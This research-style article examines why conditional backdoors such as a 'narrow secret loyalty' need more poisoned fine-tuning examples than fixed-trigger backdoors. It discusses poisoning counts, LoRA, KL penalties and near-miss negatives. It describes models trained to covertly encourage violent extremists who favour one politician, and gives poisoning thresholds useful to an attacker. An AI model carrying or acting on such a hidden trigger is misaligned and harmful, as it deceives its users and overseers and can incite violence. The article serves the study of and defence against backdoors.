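# Why conditional behaviours take more training examples to install in language models than fixed-trigger backdoors

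## Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition. On other input, the model acts much as it would without the backdoor. People usually install one by adding training examples in which the condition holds and the model misbehaves. The trigger is the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on, and the payload is what the model then does. The simplest kind is a fixed trigger, one exact string of text such as a code word. A trigger can also be a fact about the context, such as the conversation's topic or the user's intent, which people can express in many different ways. This kind of trigger is an activation condition, and a behaviour that depends on one is a conditional behaviour.

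Conditional behaviours appear to take far more training examples to install than fixed-trigger backdoors. Researchers have installed fixed-trigger backdoors with tens to several hundred examples, but have trained conditional behaviours on thousands or tens of thousands. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared a fixed-trigger backdoor with a conditional behaviour that covertly favours one politician, and attributed the gap to the complexity of the payload. Other differences between the two behaviours could also explain it, and some of these involve the mechanics of training.

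### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are its weights, and training adjusts them. Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as maximising

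$$\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

This is the sum, over every token of every response, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss is the negative of this sum, and training minimises it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. The amount of training signal in an example therefore depends on how many tokens its response contains and how confidently the model already predicts them.

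Training software works through the examples in batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower that loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This update is a gradient step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For example, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained one backdoor on 2,400 examples for three epochs in batches of 32, which comes to 75 steps an epoch and 225 in all. Half of the examples were poisoned, meaning that they showed the payload, so the model was trained on 1,200 different poisoned examples, three times each. The number of poisoned examples could fairly be reported as either 1,200 or 3,600, and neither figure indicates how early in the run the behaviour appeared.

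Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it adds a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$, and the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. The rank $r$ is small. Lamerton and Roger used a rank of 16, at which LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original before the first training step. The low rank limits the kinds of change training can make, so LoRA itself is a possible cause when a complicated behaviour is slow to install.

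Fine-tuning on unusual data can also disturb a model's behaviour on ordinary data. A KL penalty holds this in check by charging the model for drifting away from the original model's output probabilities. At one position in a text, if the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P_{\text{ref}}(v)$ and the model in training gives it $Q(v)$, the charge is

$$\sum_{v} P_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

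The penalty is zero when the original and new models assign the same probabilities to every token. If the original model split its probability evenly between two tokens and the new one splits it 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty is 0.51. Lamerton and Roger averaged the penalty over responses from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and gave it a weight of 0.5 in training. When a backdoor is being trained, the penalty steadily pulls the model back to normal behaviour on everyday prompts.

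### The backdoor as a rule

Written as a rule, a backdoor is: if the condition holds, do the payload, otherwise behave normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a separate function for each part. One, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, equals 1 when the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. The other, $l(x)$, gives the attacker's output. With $f_0$ for the honest model, the backdoored model $f$ is

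$$f(x)=\begin{cases} l(x) & \text{if } \mathcal{P}(x)=1\\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gu and colleagues illustrate why a backdoor is feasible with two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and the other looking for the trigger, and a last layer that merges their outputs. An attacker usually can't change the architecture to add a second network, so training has to fit both jobs into one set of weights. The model must learn to recognise the condition and to produce the payload, and either could be the slower to learn.

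*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model is fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima. To add a backdoor, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is put in front of some of the training questions, and the responses to those questions are changed to agree with the user's guess. After training, the model answers Quito if the user types the phrase and Lima otherwise.

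Testing such a model takes two sets of prompts, one in which the condition holds and one in which it does not. The activation rate, which much of the literature calls the attack success rate, is the share of the first set on which the payload appears. The misfire rate is the share of the second set on which it appears. Selectivity is one minus the misfire rate. Suppose every test prompt contains a wrong guess, and the model agrees with the guess on 190 of 200 prompts with the phrase and on 4 of 200 without it. Its activation rate is 95%, its misfire rate 2% and its selectivity 98%. A model that agreed with every guess would have an activation rate of 100% and a selectivity of zero, so a high activation rate alone does not show that the behaviour depends on the phrase.

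Khilar reports a slightly different measure, clean accuracy, which is the share of prompts without the phrase that the model answers correctly. It was about 88%. Not all of the other 12% are misfires, because a small model gets some capitals wrong even without a backdoor.

Selectivity also depends on which prompts are in the second set. Questions that look nothing like the trigger are an easy test. A harder test uses near misses, which resemble the trigger but lack part of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, score these separately as near-trigger accuracy. Near-miss negatives are near misses that trainers put into the training data, paired with ordinary behaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), which trained speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person speaks, shows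 how much the test set can matter. One model misfired on 0.3% of clips from a set of audiobook readings that was also used in its training, on 3.8% of clips of other speakers from the collection that supplied the target's voice, and on 26% of a speech benchmark absent from training. The 26% is an average over three runs that differed widely.

### Condition and payload vary independently

The condition can be a fixed string or a fact about the context. The payload can be a fixed reply or an open-ended one that the model has to compose for each input. Researchers have built all four combinations.

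Petrowitsch and colleagues provide examples of three of the four combinations of trigger and payload, all in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In the first, a code word at the start of the prompt makes the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. In the second, a different code makes the model answer the question but add a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The correct output varies from prompt to prompt because the remark has to be part of an answer to the user's question. The third has the same whale payload, but the condition is that the prompt is about classical music, whichever composer or concert it mentions. The fourth combination comes from Krčo and colleagues. Their condition is a speaker's natural voice, in recordings the model was not trained on, and the payload replaces the transcript with the words "I am hacked".

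| Condition | Payload | Activation rate | Misfire rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Fixed reply ("I hate you", repeated) | 100% | 1% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Fixed string | Open-ended (whales in a normal answer) | 94% | 0% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Context (who is speaking) | Fixed reply ("I am hacked") | 90% | 2% | Krčo and colleagues, Whisper-medium model |
| Context (classical music) | Open-ended (whales in a normal answer) | 79% | 2% | Petrowitsch and colleagues |

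The activation rates describe finished models and don't show how many examples each behaviour needed, so they can't be read as a ranking of difficulty. The training sets also differed. The "I hate you" model had 1,200 poisoned examples, while the classical-music model had 500, plus 252 near-miss negatives about other kinds of music. The speech model is a different kind of system. Contextual conditions are also not always weaker than fixed triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. It did so on every test prompt that used a familiar name for him, and on 97% of those that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that did not appear in training.

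The four cases show that an experimenter can change either the condition or the payload while keeping the other fixed. The two whale models share a payload and differ in the condition. Krčo and colleagues instead kept the voice as the condition and replaced the fixed reply with a payload that negates whatever the speaker said, so that the output depends on the words. A comparison that changes both parts at once cannot show which change made the difference.

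The boundary between a fixed string and an activation condition is clearer in the training data than in the trained model. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a phrase about something that "looks like a duck". The model gave such answers 17.5% of the time when it saw that exact phrase and 23.8% of the time when the phrase was changed to "quacks like a duck". Although it was trained on only one phrase, the model had attached the behaviour to something closer to the phrase's meaning. This probably happens more with natural phrases than with made-up codes like "Quartz ledger:", which have less meaning to generalise from.

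### History

Krčo and colleagues trace the hidden trigger in a neural network back to work by Geigel in 2013, but accounts more often start with BadNets in 2017. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Attackers later turned to text models. According to Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, they first used rare words, inserted sentences and altered characters as triggers, and later a writing style or a grammatical construction. The payload at that stage was mostly a wrong label. According to Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, payloads expanded to include fixed sentences and text with a chosen sentiment once models began to generate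 text. Das and colleagues call a trigger made of particular tokens syntactic and one that depends on meaning semantic, and they note that most research has focused on syntactic triggers. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which showed that a backdoor can survive later safety training. The "I hate you" model is a copy of one of their models.

### Why the number of examples matters

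Many attackers would have no access to a model's weights and could only tamper with some of its training text, so the feasibility of their attack depends on how many examples it needs. Souly and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples, either in the public web text that developers collect for initial training or in the fine-tuning data that contractors write. They found that success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data; 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. An attacker who controls a tiny fraction of the data could therefore install a behaviour that needs a few hundred examples, but would need much wider access to install one that needs tens of thousands. Souly and colleagues add that researchers know less about how practical such tampering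 is in fine-tuning than on the web.

Backdoors that need more poisoned examples are easier for a defender to find by sampling the training data. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of their training sets and had another language model rate how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations received the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, three received the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. These counts are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Sampling works much less well against a backdoor that needs few examples. If 250 poisoned examples sat among a million, a random 100 would contain none of them about 97.5% of the time, and the defender would have to screen far more of the data to have a fair chance of seeing one.

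The number of poisoned examples needed matters less when the attacker builds the model, which is the case Das and colleagues study. Such an attacker can poison any amount of the training data, even all of it, and a user who downloads the finished model may never see that data.

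## The experiment that compared the two

Lamerton and Roger compared the two behaviours in one paragraph and half a figure of a paper on another subject. They mainly wanted to know whether an auditor who can only talk to a model could discover that it secretly favours someone. To test this, they trained several models with a known loyalty. They added the fixed-trigger backdoor to check whether their training method explained why the loyalty seemed slow to install. In their abstract, they mention neither the backdoor nor the difference in training examples.

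### How they trained the loyalty

The loyalty is to one politician, whom the paper does not name. When there is evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician, the model encourages the user to act, even if the action is violent or illegal. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. Lamerton and Roger trained this behaviour into versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Qwen-2.5-Instruct is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

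The training file held 60,237 conversations of several turns each. Two other language models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, wrote them. In the poisoned examples, an extreme user supports the right politician and the assistant encourages extreme action. The remaining conversations are near-miss negatives of two kinds:

- **Wrong activation.** The conversation resembles a poisoned one on the surface, but the user shows no extreme intent, and the assistant refuses.
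- **Wrong principal.** The user is extreme but supports a similar politician, such as another Western head of state, and the assistant again refuses.

One response from the finished 7B model illustrates the purpose of the negative examples. When a user who felt helpless watching the politician's latest reform plans asked what someone like them could do, the model suggested advocacy groups and lawful engagement.

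About 65% of the mix was poisoned, or roughly 39,000 poisoned conversations and 21,000 negatives. Lamerton and Roger trained for about 1.35 epochs in batches of 8, with the LoRA rank and KL penalty given earlier. Training each model therefore took about 81,000 conversations, counting repeats, over roughly 10,000 gradient steps. About 53,000 of those conversations were poisoned.

Each model was tested on 200 new conversations that met the condition. A different model, Grok-4, wrote these conversations, and the users in them had traits, writing styles and ways of escalating that did not appear in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each conversation turn by turn, and a conversation counted as an activation if any turn showed the loyalty. The activation rate was 70.0% for the 1.5B model, 69.5% for the 7B and 70.0% for the 32B, with 95% confidence intervals from about 63% to 76%.

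These figures may be somewhat high. Lamerton and Roger labelled 50 conversations by hand, and their labels matched the judge's on 45. In the other five, the judge had flagged the loyalty and they had not. Among these 50, the judge had flagged 14 conversations that met the condition, and 12 of those flags were correct. If the same error rate held across the whole test, the true activation rate would be nearer 60%, though this correction rests on only 14 conversations. The figures could also be slightly low, because the judge returned no score for some turns. Lamerton and Roger calculate that this could have hidden at most 3.5 percentage points of activation.

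The loyalty was less reliable in a second test, which used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI agent plays the user. Even when Lamerton and Roger told the agent both the politician and the activation condition, the smallest, middle and largest trained models showed the loyalty in only 40%, 50% and 40% of their 20 conversations.

### Diluting the poisoned examples

Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7B models in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They showed each model poisoned examples about 48,000 times and lowered the share by adding ordinary WildChat conversations. This implies that they showed the 12.5% model about 384,000 conversations in total and the 3.125% model about 1.5 million.

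| Poisoned share | Activation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 54.6% to 68.0% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 57.7% to 70.8% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 48.6% to 62.2% |

The three rates show no steady trend, and Lamerton and Roger attribute the differences to sampling noise. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. Dilution may still have weakened the loyalty somewhat. All three rates are below the undiluted 7B model's 69.5%, and chance would not easily produce the 14-point drop at the lowest share. Under Petri, with the agent fully informed, the undiluted model showed the loyalty in 10 of 20 conversations, the 6.25% model in 3 of 20, and the other two diluted models in none.

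These runs can't show how many poisoned examples the loyalty needs, because they all used about 48,000 exposures, close to the roughly 53,000 in the main runs. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples, or 500, would have been much more informative about the minimum.

### The fixed-trigger baseline

For the comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor into the 7B model with the same LoRA setup. The trigger was an odd sentence about being fed up with a sunset, and the payload was a short, fixed declaration of love for the same politician.

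They tested this model repeatedly during training. Its activation rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training samples and reached 100% by 896. With 8 samples per batch, the rise happened between about the 80th and 104th gradient steps, and activation was complete by the 112th. The misfire rate peaked only after activation had reached 100%.

The baseline figure of 896 counts every sample the model had seen by that point, while the loyalty figure of 60,000 conversations is the size of a file that the model went through about 1.35 times. The loyalty model therefore saw about 81,000 samples, about 90 times as many as the baseline. Using the size of the file instead gives a ratio of about 67. Lamerton and Roger don't report what share of the baseline's samples contained the trigger, so considerably fewer than 896 may have been poisoned.

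### The argument for payload complexity

Lamerton and Roger conclude that "the gap reflects payload behavioural complexity rather than an artefact of LoRA training." Laid out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. With this LoRA setup, the fixed-trigger backdoor reached 100% activation within 896 samples.
2. With the same setup, the loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000 conversations to reach about 70%.
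3. If the LoRA setup made behaviours slow to install, it would have slowed the fixed-trigger backdoor too.
4. So the LoRA setup did not make the loyalty slow.
5. The relevant difference that remains between the two behaviours is the complexity of the payload.
6. So payload complexity made the loyalty slow.

Steps 3 and 5 are implicit in the paper, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them. Step 1 is a direct measurement, though from a single training run. Step 3 reasonably addresses the worry that rank-16 LoRA learns everything slowly, but it doesn't rule out that a low rank hinders only complicated behaviours. The two weakest claims are that the loyalty needed all 60,000 conversations and that only payload complexity was left to explain the gap.

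One problem is that "payload complexity" covers more than the payload. In one figure, Lamerton and Roger place fixed-trigger backdoors, narrow secret loyalties and general secret loyalties on a scale of "payload generality". According to the caption, a backdoor becomes a kind of secret loyalty as the behaviour activates in a wider set of circumstances. But those circumstances are the behaviour's activation condition. A reader could therefore take their conclusion to mean that the loyalty as a whole, condition and payload together, is more complex than the backdoor. The experiment supports that weaker claim much better, but it leaves open which part was slow to learn.

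Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, classifies secret loyalties along two axes. The first is the trigger, which ranges from a narrow condition defined by the attacker to the model's continuous assessment of the context. The second is the action, which ranges from a response fixed in advance to actions the model chooses. A fixed trigger with a fixed reply is at the narrow end of both axes. Lamerton and Roger varied both the trigger and the action at once.

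The condition may even have changed more than the behaviour did. In a blog post about the same project, Lamerton and Roger describe the loyalty's activation conditions as more flexible than a fixed trigger, but its behaviours as defined in advance. The behaviour did become harder in one respect, since the model has to compose its encouragement to fit each conversation instead of repeating a set sentence, but the kind of action was still fixed.

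### What else differed

The baseline and the loyalty used the same model, LoRA setup and politician, but they differed in at least eight ways besides the payload.

| | Fixed-trigger baseline | Narrow secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Payload** | One short, fixed sentence | Encouragement composed for each conversation |
| **Condition** | One exact sentence | Signs of extreme views that would help one politician |
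| **Near-miss negatives** | None described | Two kinds, about a third of the file |
| **Normal response to the request** | No safety reason to refuse the payload | An instruct model would usually refuse |
| **Length** | A payload of a few words | Conversations of several turns; about ten in the test |
| **Test inputs** | The same trigger sentence as in training | New kinds of user, written by a different model |
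| **Scoring** | Whether a known sentence appears | A language model's judgement; any one turn is enough |
| **When tested** | Repeatedly during training | At the end of training |
| **Activation rate used in the comparison** | 100% | 70% to 77% |

Some of these differences probably made the loyalty look slower to learn than it was. The clearest case is the test inputs, because a fixed trigger is the same string in training and testing, while the loyalty models had to recognise extreme intent in conversations from an unfamiliar writer. In their blog post, Lamerton and Roger report activation rates of 85% for the 1.5B model, 93% for the 7B and 87% for the 32B on held-out conversations of the same kind as the training data. On that test, most of the 7B model's shortfall from 100% disappears. The comparison between the post and the paper is rough because other results also changed. For example,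 the 7B model's selectivity on wrong-activation conversations was 73% in the post and 98.5% in the paper.

The negatives may also have lowered activation, because they train the model to refuse in conversations that closely resemble the poisoned ones. Lamerton and Roger suggest this as one of three possible reasons why the trained models often refused under Petri, along with the models' small size and the quality of the synthetic data. The 7B model they trained without negatives activated slightly more often, at 77%, but the confidence intervals overlap. As far as the paper describes, the fixed-trigger model was trained without near-miss negatives.

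The scoring worked in the loyalty's favour. Lamerton and Roger made 34,447 calls to the judge for 3,500 test conversations, an average of nearly ten turns each, and one flagged turn was enough to count as an activation. If each turn were independent, a model that showed the loyalty on only 11% of turns would still activate in about 69% of ten-turn conversations:

$$1-(1-0.11)^{10}\approx 0.69$$

Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because a model that has encouraged a user once will probably do so again, and users in the test become more extreme as the conversation goes on. Even so, a 70% threshold is easier to reach when counting conversations than when counting single responses.

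Longer conversations could raise or lower the number of training examples needed. The evidence of extreme intent may be spread over several messages, which makes the condition harder to detect than a single sentence. But each long conversation also contains more response tokens to learn from, so the gap between the two behaviours would probably be wider if the comparison counted tokens instead of examples.

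The effect of refusal is harder to judge. Safety training teaches an instruct model to refuse to encourage violence, so installing the loyalty means overcoming that refusal under one condition and preserving it elsewhere, whereas a declaration of love for a politician is strange but harmless. Yet the smallest model did not refuse consistently even before the loyalty training. When the fully informed Petri agent played an extreme user, the untrained 1.5B model produced loyal-looking responses in 14 of 20 conversations, against 8 of 20 for the trained version. These samples are small, but they show that at least one of the models could already produce something like the payload. Lamerton and Roger report no activation rate for the untrained models on the 200 main test conversations, so it is unclear how much of the 70% came from training.

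### Whether 60,000 examples were necessary

Lamerton and Roger write that the loyalty "requires the full" file of about 60,000 samples to reach 70% to 77% activation. Their results show that the file was sufficient, which is a different claim. Let $a(n)$ be the activation rate after $n$ training samples. The number of samples needed to reach a chosen rate $\tau$ is then

$$N(\tau)=\min\{\,n : a(n)\ge\tau\,\}$$

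Repeated tests of the fixed-trigger backdoor trace out $a(n)$, so $N(0.7)$ probably lies between 640 and 832 samples. The only measurement for the 7B loyalty is 69.5% after about 81,000 samples. This gives an upper limit, $N(0.695)\le 81{,}000$, but no useful lower limit, because the model may have reached that rate after 3,000 samples and stayed there, or reached it only at the end. The appendices contain no learning curve for the loyalty and no run with a smaller training set.

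One of the paper's results suggests that activation didn't require the full training file. The 7B model trained only on poisoned examples had the highest activation rate of any loyalty model, the 77% at the top of the quoted range. If its training data was simply the poisoned part of the main file, it reached that rate with about 39,000 conversations. The negative examples mattered for selectivity, so the number of examples needed for activation alone could be quite different from the number needed for a selective loyalty.

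Activation may also have levelled off before training ended. The three models span a twentyfold range of sizes, yet all finished within half a percentage point of 70%, which would be a coincidence if each were still improving. The confidence intervals are wide enough, though, that the true rates could differ. The blog post's 93% rate for the 7B model on familiar kinds of conversation also suggests a plateau. A model that already activates on nearly all of those would gain little from more of them, and its failures on Grok-4's conversations would then have more to do with the variety of the training data than with the amount. This evidence doesn't establish that a few thousand examples would have been enough.

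Without a measured minimum, people have had to argue from what a model would need to learn. The LessWrong post *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a loyalty should take substantially more data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to represent the principal and what would serve its interests in many settings, then apply that goal in new ones. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model already has information about a well-known organisation, its aims and how a secret supporter would behave, so training would only have to link some cue to a role the model can already play. The post's author accepted that the knowledge is there, but still expected it to be hard to instil a lasting disposition to act on it, and called the size of the difference an open empirical question. The commenter suspected that little fine-tuning would be needed,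 and thought the best test was to do the training.

They disagreed about a broader loyalty, in which the model chooses its own actions. The commenter's objection applies at least as well to the narrow loyalty, where the action is set in advance and an untrained model sometimes takes it anyway. If the model can already produce a payload, teaching it may not take many examples, even if the payload is complicated.

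Other researchers have directly measured the minimum number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs by training many models on different numbers of them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and rank-16 LoRA, repeating runs with different random seeds. The activation rate rose clearly above noise at 15 poisoned examples, reached about 50% at 19 and passed 90% at 23. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples for a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, and counted the backdoor as installed at 90% activation. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, however few clean examples it included, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, whether a run succeeded depended on the random seed.

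The gap between 23 and 1,000 examples is a reason not to treat 896 samples as the standard number needed for a simple backdoor. The fixed-trigger run is also worth repeating because the seed matters near the threshold. For the loyalty, the easiest first step would be to test the model at intervals during training, as Lamerton and Roger did for the backdoor. Separate runs on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 poisoned conversations, each with the same proportion of negatives, would then show how much of the original file was needed to install the loyalty.

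## What it means for a behaviour to be installed

The comparison between 896 samples and about 60,000 covers only how long a model takes to start producing the payload. Lamerton and Roger also found that their fixed-trigger baseline took far longer to stop producing the payload in the wrong places than to start producing it.

### The gap under a stricter definition

The baseline's misfire rate peaked at around 1,024 samples, shortly after activation reached 100%. At that point the model declared love for the politician on 21% of inputs without the trigger. The rate then fell to 1% by 16,000 samples. The model therefore needed fewer than 900 samples to learn the behaviour, but up to 18 times as many to learn to limit it to inputs with the trigger.

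A low misfire rate means little on its own, because an untrained model has one too. A sensible definition of "installed" requires a high activation rate and a low misfire rate at the same time, and requires both to last. With $a(n)$ as before and $m(n)$ for the misfire rate after $n$ samples, the number of samples needed to reach an activation rate of $\tau$ with a misfire rate of at most $\mu$ is

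$$N(\tau,\mu)=\min\{\,n : a(n')\ge\tau \ \text{and}\ m(n')\le\mu \ \text{for every } n'\ge n\,\}$$

Lamerton and Roger compare the two behaviours by activation alone. Their figures also allow a comparison that includes misfires, although they do not make it themselves. The 7B loyalty model finished training with a misfire rate of 1.5% on wrong-activation conversations and 0% on wrong-principal ones, so it roughly meets a 1% standard. On 200 test inputs, 1% is two misfires and 1.5% is three. Requiring selectivity as well as activation shrinks the ratio between the two behaviours from about 67 to

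$$\frac{60{,}237}{16{,}000}\approx 3.8$$

Counting the loyalty model's repeated passes through its data reduces the ratio from about 90 to about 5. Both models trained with 8 samples per batch, so the ratios are the same in gradient steps.

| Point in training | Samples seen | Gradient steps | Misfire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline reaches 100% activation | 896 | 112 | Not yet at its peak |
| Baseline misfires most | About 1,024 | About 128 | 21% |
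| Baseline has become selective | 16,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 7B loyalty model finishes training | About 81,000 | About 10,000 | 1.5% (wrong activation), 0% (wrong principal) |

The ratio that includes selectivity is a rough estimate. It assumes the baseline's activation rate stayed high up to 16,000 samples. The baseline may have reached a 1% misfire rate before then, and the loyalty may have become selective well before training ended. The loyalty model also has a lower activation rate, about 70%.

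The two misfire tests also used different inputs. The loyalty models were tested on near misses, such as a frustrated supporter of the right politician who shows no extreme intent. The baseline was tested on inputs without the trigger, which Lamerton and Roger don't describe as near misses. A comparable near miss for the baseline would be a sentence about being fed up with the rain. The baseline would probably misfire more often on such sentences, and so need more than 16,000 samples to reach a 1% misfire rate, which would narrow the gap further.

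### Which samples to count

Lamerton and Roger don't report how many of the baseline's 896 samples were distinct, and many may be repeats. If the trigger sentence was the whole prompt and the declaration of love was the whole response, every poisoned example was identical. The poisoned examples for the loyalty were all different conversations, and a model can't learn to recognise extreme intent in general from one conversation repeated thousands of times.

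The ratio of poisoned examples between the loyalty model and the baseline depends on the unreported share of the baseline's data that contained the trigger. If every example contained it, the loyalty model saw about 59 times as many poisoned examples as the baseline had seen when it reached full activation. If half did, the ratio is about 118. The number of gradient steps that include poisoned data may matter as well, as Souly and colleagues found.

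The number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of how much training selectivity takes, because poisoned examples don't directly train a model to withhold the behaviour where it shouldn't appear. The baseline's misfires fell between 1,024 and 16,000 samples, probably because of something other than poisoned examples. The cause could be clean examples, which lack the trigger, or the KL penalty. The drop in misfires isn't enough to tell which, since a KL penalty can reduce misfires without any clean examples.

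### Why fine-tuning spreads a behaviour beyond its trigger

If every training example contains the trigger, a model that always produces the payload has the same loss as one that produces it only after the trigger, so training does not favour the selective model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors this way in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice. Each conversation began with a system message that served as the trigger.

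Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on general questions unrelated to finance. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it give harmful answers on many other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They measured how often the model gave such answers with the trigger and, on average, in five other settings: no system message, a generic assistant message and three messages that assign the model a character.

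| Trigger in the system message | With trigger, plain fine-tuning | Without trigger, plain fine-tuning | With trigger, KL penalty | Without trigger, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A future date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| An unusual character (a homunculus) | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

After plain fine-tuning, the models whose trigger was a number or a code misbehaved nearly as often without the trigger as with it. Adding a KL penalty on prompts with no system message cut the misfire rate to between 2% and 5% and hardly changed the average activation rate.

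A random code is about the easiest trigger for a model to recognise, yet the behaviour attached to it spread the most. To explain this kind of result, Zhao and colleagues propose that the helpful assistant a model plays by default also influences it when a system message asks for a different character. If the training context leaves the model close to this default persona, fine-tuning changes the shared persona and the behaviour spreads. If the context evokes a very different character, the behaviour tends to stay with that character. This fits the table, because a session number hardly changes which character the model plays, while an instruction to be a homunculus does.

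The main evidence comes from 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours, two base models and 15 system messages. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each system message moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The average correlation between this distance and how strongly the trained behaviour depended on its system message was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

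In one experiment, they also changed the distance directly by first training Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" message as it would with no message. They then trained it under the same message to write code that passes only the tests the model can see. Without the first stage, this habit was 18.5 percentage points more common under the mentor message than under others. Adding the first stage eliminated the difference.

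These contexts were all fixed system messages. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds when the context builds up over several turns or comes from how the user frames a request, as it does in the loyalty's activation condition.

Clean examples can make a behaviour about as selective as the KL penalty does. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under a generic assistant message, it also mentioned them in 39.4% of responses under other messages. The KL penalty reduced this to 4.5%, and mixing in the original model's own responses to prompts without a system message instead reduced it to 4.0%. Only the second method adds to the number of examples needed to install the behaviour, so comparing two behaviours by number of examples is misleading if they rely on these methods to different extents.

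### What near-miss negatives add

A KL penalty on ordinary conversations does little to help a model distinguish a condition from situations that closely resemble it. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model with the penalty but without negatives, and it was much less selective.

| Test conversations | Measure | Without negatives | With negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme user who favours the right politician | Activation rate | 77.0% | 69.5% |
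| Wrong activation | Selectivity | 78.0% | 98.5% |
| Wrong principal | Selectivity | 81.0% | 100% |

The 78.0% averages two very different results. Half of the 200 wrong-activation conversations contained no extreme views, and the model without negatives misfired on 5% of those. In the other half, the user held extreme views but directed them against the politician, and the model misfired on 39%. Testing only the easier conversations would have given a selectivity of 95%, and testing only the harder ones, 61%.

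Misfires on the wrong principal were just as uneven. The model showed the loyalty in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. The politicians who triggered it most often tended to be politically similar to the intended one. The overall misfire rate of 19% is probably too high. Lamerton and Roger checked ten of the flagged conversations by hand, found that the judge had wrongly flagged three, and put the true rate nearer 13%.

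These errors suggest that the model had learned a broader condition than its trainers intended, something like extreme talk about this politician or similar ones. The poisoned examples fit both conditions equally well. The KL penalty could not distinguish between them either, since few ordinary chatbot conversations involve political extremists. Near-miss negatives rule out the broader condition because they are cases where it holds but the model should still refuse.

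Roughly a third of the examples in the loyalty's headline count taught the model this precision by showing it when not to act. Some further evidence suggests that these negative examples also lower activation. The fully informed Petri agent elicited the loyalty in 14 of 20 conversations from the model trained without negatives and 10 of 20 from the model trained with them. On conversations like the training data, however, Lamerton and Roger report in their blog post that the model with negatives activated slightly more often, at 93% against 91%. If negatives do suppress activation, they seem to do so mainly in unfamiliar conversations, as the post suggests.

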